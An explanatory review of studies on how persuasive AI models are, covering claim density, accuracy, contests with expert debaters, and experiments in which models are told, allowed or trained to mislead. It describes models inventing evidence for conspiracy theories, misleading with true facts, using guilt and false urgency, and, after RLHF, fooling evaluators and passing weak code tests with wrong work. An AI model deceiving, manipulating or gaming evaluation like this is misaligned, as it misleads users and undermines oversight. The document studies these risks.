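GPT-4o extracted 466,769 fact-checkable claims from 668,823 messages, or about seven for every ten messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate) and gave a brief justification and links to its sources. Claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate.

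Two professional fact-checkers repeated the work on 198 messages. Their averaged results correlated with the models' at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. These correlations are high partly because the researchers picked messages spread evenly from zero to ten claims and from 0 to 100 in accuracy. Messages that differ this much are easier to rank than the mostly accurate ones that make up most of the dataset. A correlation also can't reveal a constant error, since a judge that scored every claim ten points too low would correlate just as well. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check doesn't show whether the judge was equally reliable on messages from other models.

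### Which instructions persuaded best

The third experiment used only commercial models that were recent at the time: GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o. The table shows how much each instruction's effect differed from that of the plain instruction, in points on the 0–100 scale.

| Instruction | All experiments | Third experiment | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
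| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Free choice | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

The information instruction shifted opinions by 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the plain instruction, which shifted them by 8.3. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than giving the model no strategy. In research on human canvassers, deep canvassing has changed attitudes durably, so its poor result here may apply only to models in short text chats. Users may not feel that a program is listening to them, and in a seven-turn chat, a few turns of listening leave little time for argument.

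Instructions that led models to make more claims generally made them more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99) because only eight instructions were compared.

The researchers also asked participants whether they felt they had learned a lot. The average answer for each instruction had a correlation of 0.90 with persuasion, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes from GPT-4o miscounting claims in certain writing styles. However, people may be more likely to say a conversation taught them something if it persuaded them.

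### Size, persuasion training and personalization

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared the information instruction with several other ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Reward modeling, Llama 3.1 | 2.32 |
| Information instruction instead of the plain one | 2.29 |
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
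| Reward modeling, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Personalization | 0.43 |
| Imitating successful conversations, Llama 3.1 | 0.26 (not significant) |

The researchers measured model size by computing power. Among open models that they had all trained for conversation in the same way, a tenfold increase in computing power shifted opinions by a further 1.83 points. Among commercial models, the gain was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Companies refine these models by their own undisclosed methods, which can matter more than size. The newer version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although both are probably much larger.

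Model size seems to matter less when a model writes a single message. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, a 2025 study by a team that also included Hackenburg and Tappin, tested messages from 24 models and found no significant link between size and persuasion after adjusting for whether a message was coherent and on topic. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, mid-sized models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were already as persuasive as human writers, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than people either. A small model can evidently learn to write one competent message, but a longer conversation may give a larger model more chances to use the information it has learned.

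Conversations were also more persuasive than single messages. In the experiments with UK adults, a 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation shifted them by 2.9 points more. Between 36 and 42 percent of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

The team tried two kinds of persuasion training. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment had no clear effect. For the other kind, reward modeling, the team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of the small Llama 3.1 8B from 5.9 to 9.0 points, about the same as that of the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their replies are more consistent, which would leave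 fewer distinct options to choose from.

To personalize their arguments, models received the participant's initial rating and reasons and, in the later experiments, details such as age, gender and political party. The researchers put this information into the prompt, the training examples or the reward model. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points without it, and no method added more than one point. These figures measure only how much opinions changed, not how the models changed their arguments to suit the reader.

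### How accuracy varied

Overall, the fact-checking model rated 81 percent of claims as accurate. Accuracy fell when models received the information instruction. The table shows results from the third experiment, with the average for the other seven instructions before each arrow and the result for the information instruction after it.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect in points |
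|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

The accuracy of the extra claims was probably lower than these percentages. The newer GPT-4o made about 7.4 accurate claims per conversation under the other instructions and about 17.3 under the information instruction. The information instruction therefore added roughly ten accurate claims and eight or nine inaccurate ones, so only about 54 percent of the additional claims were accurate. This figure is approximate because the researchers averaged accuracy over conversations rather than over claims, but it fits the idea that a model uses its best evidence first and then adds claims it is less likely to get right.

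GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o also each scored between 8 and 16 points lower on accuracy in the second experiment than in the third, even though both experiments drew on the same set of positions. Comparisons within an experiment are therefore safer to rely on than any single accuracy figure.

Among the open models given the same training for conversation, larger ones were more accurate. The commercial models did not follow this pattern. In the second experiment, more than 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the tiny Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older, had an inaccuracy rate about 13 percentage points lower. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

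Reward modeling lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points for the Llama models. Training them to imitate successful conversations raised that share by 4.9 points, without making the models clearly more or less persuasive. For the commercial models, reward modeling had no clear effect on accuracy, although it increased persuasion in the third experiment. The paper's conclusion that methods that increased persuasion "systematically" decreased accuracy is therefore too strong for this kind of training.

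To see the effect of combining every method, the researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. These shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30 percent, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent, or about one, were inaccurate.

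### A contest with expert persuaders

People can also cite facts, so a fair test should compare models with people who have prepared. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with several groups of people. All the models were given the information instruction when arguing about politics. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or a model.

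| Human persuaders | Their effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. Of these debaters, 43 returned for coaching, where they could practice against the AI, study its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual in any group was reliably more persuasive than the models.

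The debaters wrote 54 words per message in about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to about 51 words and 92 seconds per message, the number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate, so a single accuracy figure for AI would be misleading. The human figures also matter for judging the risk, because voters end up no worse informed if a model replaces a campaigner who would have misled them just as often.

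In a fundraising test, participants who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 17.2 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did. Those who talked with professional canvassers gave 6.4 pence more than the control group. The effect on donations was no longer detectable in a follow-up survey months later, and the effects on opinions had shrunk substantially for both models and human persuaders.

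Earlier comparisons were less favorable to models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, models and people were almost equally persuasive, with a statistically insignificant difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favor. But results differed between studies, and about 76 percent of the variation between estimates was beyond what chance would explain.

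The average combines very different tests. Five of the 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven concern single messages instead of conversations. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the type of conversation and the subject together accounted for 82 percent of the variation between studies, but three factors can easily fit 12 estimates closely. Their search ended in May 2025, before the contest with expert persuaders began. The contest therefore doesn't contradict the meta-analysis, which mostly describes weaker models in less favorable conditions.

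A result from formal debating falls between the two. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2 percent of its 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters and ranked sixth of 21 competitors. But the raters judged who debated better, not whether their own opinions had changed.

### Does claim density cause persuasion?

The figure of 0.30 points per claim comes from comparing averages for whole instructions, not individual conversations, so it isn't necessarily the effect of adding a claim to a conversation. Comparing individual conversations could mislead, because a skeptical participant may keep asking for evidence and so receive many claims while changing opinion very little. The researchers assigned instructions at random, so skeptics should be about equally common under each one.

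The comparison shows the effect of a claim only if the instructions affected persuasion solely through the number of claims, which is unlikely. A model told to use deep canvassing asks more questions and argues less, and one told to appeal to norms talks about what other people think. Claim density also rises with length, and a model that writes more will explain more and answer more objections.

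Some results don't fit the 0.30 figure well. In the third experiment, the norms instruction produced 7.6 more claims than the plain one, which should have added about 2.3 points, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive. Reward modeling added 1.15 claims to the Llama models' conversations, which should have raised persuasion by about 0.35 points, but it rose by 2.32. Most of that gain must have come from something else, such as more relevant claims or better replies to what the user had written. Grok-3 made more claims than any other model in the third experiment but was less persuasive than GPT-4.5.

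The gain per claim also seems to shrink as claims accumulate. In the third experiment, the information instruction added 17.5 claims and 2.8 points, or 0.16 points per claim. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues allowed for this by using a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 to 10 claims counts as much as going from 20 to 40. On this scale, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion between their human and AI groups. The fit is very close, but it again relies on a small number of group averages.

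Limiting the length and speed of the models' replies is a stronger test because it changes the same models experimentally. The limits reduced participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were by about 12 points each. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only 6 to 7 points, which suggests that the limits mainly affected the information in the conversation. But the limits cut words, claims and speed at once, so the test can't show that the loss of claims made the models less persuasive.

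The debaters' own claims are another reason for doubt. After coaching, they made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, for an implied total of about 4.6. The limited models made about 12 and were no more persuasive. If claims had the same effect for both, the gap between the limited and unlimited models implies that the limited models should have beaten the debaters by three to four points. People may choose their claims better or persuade in ways that counting claims doesn't capture.

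Removing facts from a model's arguments is a more direct test. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in recent elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The models relied more on relevant facts and evidence than on sophisticated psychological techniques. In one experiment, models told not to use facts were much less persuasive. Information therefore probably does cause some of the persuasion, but the number of claims is only a rough measure of information. Adding ten irrelevant statistics to a text would not necessarily make it more persuasive.

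Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take real political action. For their fundraising test, they instead told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve.

### Why false claims can accompany persuasion

The most persuasive conversations contained many inaccurate claims, but the inaccuracy may not have made them persuasive. The information instruction could increase persuasion and errors separately. It makes a model cite more evidence, which persuades people, and it also makes the model run out of facts it can state accurately, which leads to errors.

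Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this by predicting the average opinion change in each condition from two numbers:

opinion change = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims).

Here *b* is the gain from an additional accurate claim, and *c* is the extra gain if that claim is inaccurate instead. *c* was not significantly above zero in any of the three experiments. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to fabricate evidence made it less accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

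A value of zero for *c* would mean that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, not that false claims have no effect. Suppose each claim adds 0.2 points, whether or not it is true. A conversation with 20 accurate claims and one with 12 accurate and 8 inaccurate claims would then each add 4 points. Replacing a true claim with a false one would not change the total. But removing the 8 false claims without replacing them would lower it by 1.6 points, so a company that trains a model only to persuade would have no reason to remove them.

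The evidence for this is not very precise. Conditions with more claims usually also had more inaccurate ones, so their effects are hard to separate. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to test the effect of inaccuracy well.

The contest with experts supports the same explanation. After Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, models and people no longer differed clearly in persuasiveness. Falsehood probably doesn't explain AI's overall lead, because some of the models were more accurate than their human opponents.

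Models can evidently be persuasive without being so inaccurate. With the information instruction, GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o shifted opinions by almost the same amount (15.5 and 15.4 points), but 72 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate, compared with 62 percent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 also made fewer claims.

### Accuracy on opposite sides of an election

A model's accuracy can also depend on which side it argues for. Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents.

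This gap may exist because the models' training text contains more false claims in support of these candidates, or because the models repeated the candidates' own inaccurate statements. A fact-checker with a political leaning could also create or exaggerate the gap, which is another reason to have people from both sides check a sample of the claims. With only two candidates in each country, the effect of ideology is hard to separate from the records of particular politicians. Comparing accuracy across several hundred policy positions, balanced between left and right, would better test whether models are generally less accurate when they argue for the right.

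## Testing models that are told, allowed or trained to mislead

In the UK persuasion experiments, accuracy fell even when nobody had told the models to deceive. Other researchers have set out to study misleading arguments, using three kinds of experiment. In the first, they tell a model to mislead, for example by defending a theory they know is false. In the second, they allow it to invent evidence but don't require it to. In the third, they don't mention deception, but the model's training rewarded answers that people believed, including some that were wrong.

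Telling a model to mislead tests how well it can deceive and whether its safeguards stop it. Allowing it to mislead tests how often it invents evidence when it could also use real evidence. Only studying the effects of training can show that ordinary development produces misleading arguments that nobody asked for. Many experiments combine an instruction with permission, so researchers can't always separate the two effects.

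### Permission to invent evidence

The usual starting point is Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), the source of the data that Carrasco-Farré analysed. Five Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on subjects where few people have fixed opinions, such as ethical rules for space exploration. The 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it and then rated their support again.

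The models wrote arguments under four prompts. One asked for a case that would win over a skeptic, one for an expert mix of logos, ethos and pathos, and one for logical reasoning. The fourth let the model make up facts, statistics and credible-sounding sources, and it produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Rhetorical and emotional language worked less well than reasoning and evidence, even when the evidence was inaccurate. The significance tests that Anthropic describes compare models and human writers, not prompts, so chance may account for some of the difference between prompts. The shifts in opinion were also small, with most participants moving by one point or not at all.

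Anthropic did not report how the texts differed between prompts or how many facts the models invented. Carrasco-Farré found extra moral vocabulary under all four prompts but did not measure evidence. The fourth prompt allowed the models to invent evidence, but it also drew their attention to statistics and sources, which the prompt for logical reasoning did not do. Its success could therefore come from citing more evidence, real or invented. A prompt that asked for real statistics and sources would have made a better comparison.

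### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared arguments for false conclusions with arguments against them. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who started between 25 and 75 took part, so that everyone's confidence could rise or fall. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. A fact-checking model with web access classified 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true.

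The first three experiments used GPT-4o. In the first two, the prompt allowed it to invent evidence whichever side it argued. The table counts a claim as false if it supported the model's own side and the fact-checking model scored it below 40 out of 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief, arguing for | Fall in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
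|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it refuted them. Removing its safeguards made no clear difference, because the standard version already followed its instructions in 97 percent of conversations. One participant was 49 percent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. GPT-4o agreed and supplied invented evidence, which raised the participant's certainty to 99 percent. In a second conversation, GPT-4o rebutted the false claims, and the participant's certainty fell to 10 percent.

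The averages don't show how differently belief changed in the two groups. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory more often produced small shifts. Participants also said that the model promoting the theory gave them more information that was new to them (6.2 against 5.1 on a 10-point scale). Invented facts may partly explain this, since they are usually new to the reader.

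Corrections more than reversed the effect, lowering average belief to 5.8 points below its starting level in the first experiment and 3.2 points below in the second. But participants had just read that the AI might have used false information. People who encounter such arguments outside an experiment would rarely get that warning so soon.

### Misleading with accurate claims

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments for the theories became about two-thirds less persuasive, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before.

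Some of the drop came from the 14.8 percent of conversations in which GPT-4o did not argue for the theory. In these conversations, it often began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. These figures imply that belief rose by nearly eight points in the remaining conversations. By this estimate, roughly three of the seven points lost relative to the standard version came from conversations that backfired and four from weaker arguments. Costello and colleagues attribute more of the drop to the conversations that backfired.

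The third experiment used different participants, about 11 years younger on average than those in the second, so the comparison is not randomized. But both groups responded similarly to arguments against the theories, which makes it unlikely that the younger group was simply harder to persuade.

GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points while making mostly accurate claims. Even in the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy scores, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, someone could mention that NASA appears to have erased its original recordings of the first moon landing but leave out that broadcast copies survive. This would make a hoax sound more likely without stating anything false. The result for the most accurate conversations is only a correlation,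 and some theories may have more true facts in their favor.

The fourth experiment tested four newer models, again with permission to invent evidence and with each company's normal safeguards:

| Told to argue for the theory | Change in belief | Complied | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
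| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6 percent. In Kanke's test of fallacies on request, by contrast, GPT-5.5 produced unlabelled fallacies far more often than Claude Opus 4.7. A model's refusals on one kind of misleading task apparently do little to predict how its maker's next model will behave on another.

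The newer models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, twice as many as the standard GPT-4o, which may partly explain the larger shifts. But people were more cautious about what they would publish than about what they believed. The share who would post in support of a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they read the case against it. The share rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok after they read the case for it, but neither increase was statistically significant.

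### Honest and deceptive explanations

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a false verdict from the effect of the argument for it. In their experiment, 589 people rated true and false news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then told them whether each headline was true, and they could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3. Both groups got a mix of honest and deceptive feedback.

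A false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the verdict accounted for about 70 percent of the total effect.

Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The two sets of explanations did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so none of these is a likely cause. The difference may come from the rating scale. If someone rates a true headline 4 out of 5, an honest explanation can raise the rating by only one point, but a deceptive one can lower it by three. When people's initial ratings are mostly right, deceptive explanations can therefore change them more, even if their arguments are no better.

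Danry and colleagues did not preregister this comparison, which is another reason to treat it cautiously. MIT Media Lab's project page, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation*, also lists a paper whose title describes self-explaining deceptive AI systems as "just as convincing as honest" ones.

The researchers also coded whether each explanation was logically valid, that is, whether the explanation, if true, would guarantee the verdict. Suppose the headline is "Town still bans dogs from its beach". The explanation "This is false because the council lifted the ban last year" is valid, even if the council never lifted it. "This is false because many residents dislike the ban" is not, since an unpopular ban can stay in force.

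For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations produced belief ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones, so readers seem to have noticed at least some of the gaps in reasoning. For true headlines, ratings were 0.31 points lower with invalid explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Deception about a true headline aims to lower belief, so this difference, if real, would mean that invalid explanations were more effective. The evidence that bad logic weakens deception is therefore limited to attempts to make false headlines look true.

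Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognize invalid arguments. This would help with the unpopular beach ban, but not with the invented council decision, which the reader would have to look up.

### Manipulative tactics

Besides giving false evidence, a model can mislead by trying to weaken someone's judgment through guilt or false urgency. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested such tactics at Google DeepMind with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, a choice between two fictional investment funds or a choice between two fictional health supplements.

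One version of the model had a hidden goal and an instruction to use manipulative cues to achieve it. Another version had a hidden goal but was told not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. A control group read cards that favored one side. In the policy conversations, a model judge looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- creating doubt about the person's surroundings
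- creating doubt about the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when it wasn't. The model had a hidden goal even without the instruction, so the 8.8 percent isn't an estimate of how often Gemini manipulates people who ask it ordinary questions.

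The extra manipulation often made no detectable difference. In the policy conversations, both versions changed beliefs more often than the cards did, but neither was clearly better. In the finance task, the manipulative version strengthened existing beliefs more often, but it did not reverse more beliefs or lead more people to invest their bonus. In the health task, it did reverse more beliefs. These outcomes record only whether a belief grew stronger or changed sides, so they could miss small differences in how much people's beliefs changed.

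Participants were less likely to move toward the model's position when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned others or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. It is unclear which caused which, because a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons they made.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, gave eight models inherently harmful goals, such as running a financial scam. GPT-4o played the target in conversations of up to 15 turns. A model judge scored 15 unethical strategies from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). Deceptive information and manipulative emotional appeals were the most common strategies for most of the models. Deceptive information averaged 1.81 on the harmful tasks but was much rarer on 100 ethically neutral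 ones, so the models seem to have lied mainly when the goal called for it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the 472 harmful tasks, but it used unethical strategies heavily in the tasks it accepted. This suggests that its safety training affected whether it took part more than how it behaved afterwards. The comparison with other models is uneven because each model's score covers only the tasks it accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also served as the judge, although human checkers found 92.6 percent of its labels accurate.

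On the neutral tasks, GPT-4o's average score also rose from 0.24 to 0.29 under pressures such as a deadline or a penalty for failing, and Claude's use of guilt rose from 0.70 to 1.28 when it had information about the target's vulnerabilities.

No people took part in these conversations, so Liu and colleagues' results show the models' tactics but not how those tactics affect people. The models may also have used the tactics more than they would with real people. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced real participants with simulated ones, Gemini's rate of manipulative cues rose in both experimental conditions.

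### What false evidence adds

An invented fact might persuade better than a real one because the writer can shape it to fit the argument. It might also persuade about equally well, in which case permission to invent helps only where real evidence is scarce. When a model argues for something true, real evidence is plentiful, so permission should make little difference if invented facts only fill gaps, but should still help if they are inherently more persuasive.

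Costello and colleagues' results mostly fit the second explanation. Without permission to invent, GPT-4o was much less persuasive when promoting conspiracy theories, but not clearly less persuasive when arguing against them. The version without safeguards used false claims against the theories more than twice as often as the standard version, yet it was no more persuasive. This evidence is limited because the standard GPT-4o seldom invented things when arguing against a theory, even with permission, so withdrawing permission changed little.

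Among the newer models, a higher share of false claims also did not go with greater persuasion. Of the three models that complied, Claude had the lowest share of false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini had the highest share and raised belief the least. With only three models, other differences between them could easily produce this order. The weak test of fabrication in the UK experiments also found no significant gain in persuasion.

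The same explanation could account for the contrast with Akbulut and colleagues' policy conversations, where an instruction not to deceive did not clearly make the model less persuasive. Policies usually have real arguments on both sides, while most conspiracy theories have few real arguments for them. It would also explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over human persuaders in the quiz was largest for wrong answers, if models find plausible reasons for a wrong answer more easily than people do.

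Allowing a model to mislead doesn't necessarily make it offer more evidence. GPT-4o made 12.6 substantive claims per conversation when it could invent them and 12.0 when it could not. These averages combine arguments for and against the theories, so they could hide a larger drop in claims that supported the theories. Still, they suggest that permission mainly let the model choose claims that better fit its conclusion. On present evidence, deception increases persuasion most when the facts contradict the persuader's position. A more decisive test would replace some true claims in an argument with false ones of the same length and relevance, and show each version to a random half of the readers.

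### Models trained on human approval

A model may learn to mislead without being told or allowed to. Many companies train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters sometimes approve wrong answers because they sound right, the training also rewards such answers.

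Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models that are now several generations old. A version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came either from ratings of similar arguments or from general preferences that users expressed on Chatbot Arena. A second model wrote programs. Its reward depended on whether a program passed two simple tests, which imitated the way human evaluators check code.

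The researchers then had people judge answers from before and after the training, giving them three minutes for each question or ten for each program. These evaluators did not know which version of the model had written each answer, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Reward | Increase in approval, in points | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
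| General preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Simple program tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. If accuracy stayed the same, a 6.0-point rise in approval and a 15.6-point rise in errors imply that the share of answers that were both correct and accepted fell by about five points. The training therefore seems to have made wrong answers more convincing and also made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones.

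Llama 2 invented evidence before and after the training. Before it, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more plausible. In one case, the trained model used fabricated statistics to support a wrong answer about the finances of academic publishers, and an evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also picked out real passages that seemed to support wrong answers. Its causal fallacies were subtler than the obvious ones that evaluators had often caught before the training. Wen and colleagues give examples of these changes but do not count how often each occurred, so their relative importance is unknown.

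The time limit probably increased the effect. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which is too much to read carefully in three minutes. Evaluators therefore had to rely partly on the model's argument, as people do when they ask a chatbot about a document they haven't read. With an hour, they would presumably catch more of the errors.

Later evidence on larger models is indirect. In the UK experiments, reward modeling reduced accuracy only slightly. This doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' result, because it rewarded changes of opinion instead of approval and did not retrain the models.

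Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. A method that worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than chance on their model. When they instead rewarded the models for correct answers, accuracy improved and the models misled evaluators far less often. This requires questions with known answers, but many political and moral arguments are about questions that have none.

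## Comparing arguments written with and without knowledge of the reader

A model given information about its reader can tailor its argument to that person. If the prompt describes a homeowner as retired and religious, the model might argue for solar panels as a way to care for creation, or it might change only a few words of the argument it gives everyone. Researchers call this microtargeting when a campaign does it. Many studies test either whether the text changes or whether the changed text persuades better, but not both.

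### Wording for different personalities

Psychologists often describe personality by five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions). In *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Płudowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether models choose different words for readers with different traits. Using prompts similar to those in their later *Mind What You Ask For*, they asked 19 models to write persuasive text on a topic such as the death penalty for a man or woman with a low, medium or high level of one trait.

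From research on personality, the team derived 15 pairings of a trait with a kind of word, such as anxiety words for neurotic readers and achievement words ("best", "win") for conscientious ones. Even the most responsive model showed only seven of the 15. For extraversion and agreeableness, too few models responded for the team to analyze any pairing further. The table shows the clearest changes between readers low and high in a trait:

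| Trait | Kind of word | Change in share of all words, in points | Models with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Negative emotion | +0.56 | 6 |
| Neuroticism | Anxiety | +0.41 | 9 |
| Conscientiousness | Achievement | +0.44 | 5 |
| Openness | Thinking ("know", "think") | −1.76 | 2 |

A rise of 0.41 points is about one extra anxiety word in every 240 words. This overstates the typical change, because each average covers only the models with a significant result. The drop in thinking words for open-minded readers is the opposite of what the team expected and may be due to chance. If the team tested all 19 models, about one would pass the usual significance threshold by chance.

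The result for anxiety is more solid, but its meaning is unclear. A word count treats "you should worry about this" and "you have no need to worry" alike, so the arguments written for anxious readers may have been alarming or reassuring. The study had no human readers, so it can't show whether either approach works.

### Disinformation for a chosen audience

Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation, and Disinformation*, had eight models write news articles supporting 324 false stories. Some prompts named no audience, while others gave the reader's country, generation and political orientation, in 150 combinations. The models produced about 1.6 million texts in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. In one article about deaths after COVID-19 vaccination, written for a right-wing American baby boomer,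 the victim was a 67-year-old retired Marine from Texas.

A classifier checked the articles for 11 techniques from the news scheme of Piskorski and colleagues. It detected an average of 3.01 different techniques in the generic articles and 4.28 in the personalized ones, an increase of 42 percent. The average varied little with the reader's generation (4.17 to 4.36) but more with the reader's politics, from 3.93 for centrists to 4.44 for the far left and 4.51 for the far right. Leite and colleagues suggest that the models treat people with extreme views as more receptive to manipulation. The models may also just have imitated how far-right and far-left outlets write.

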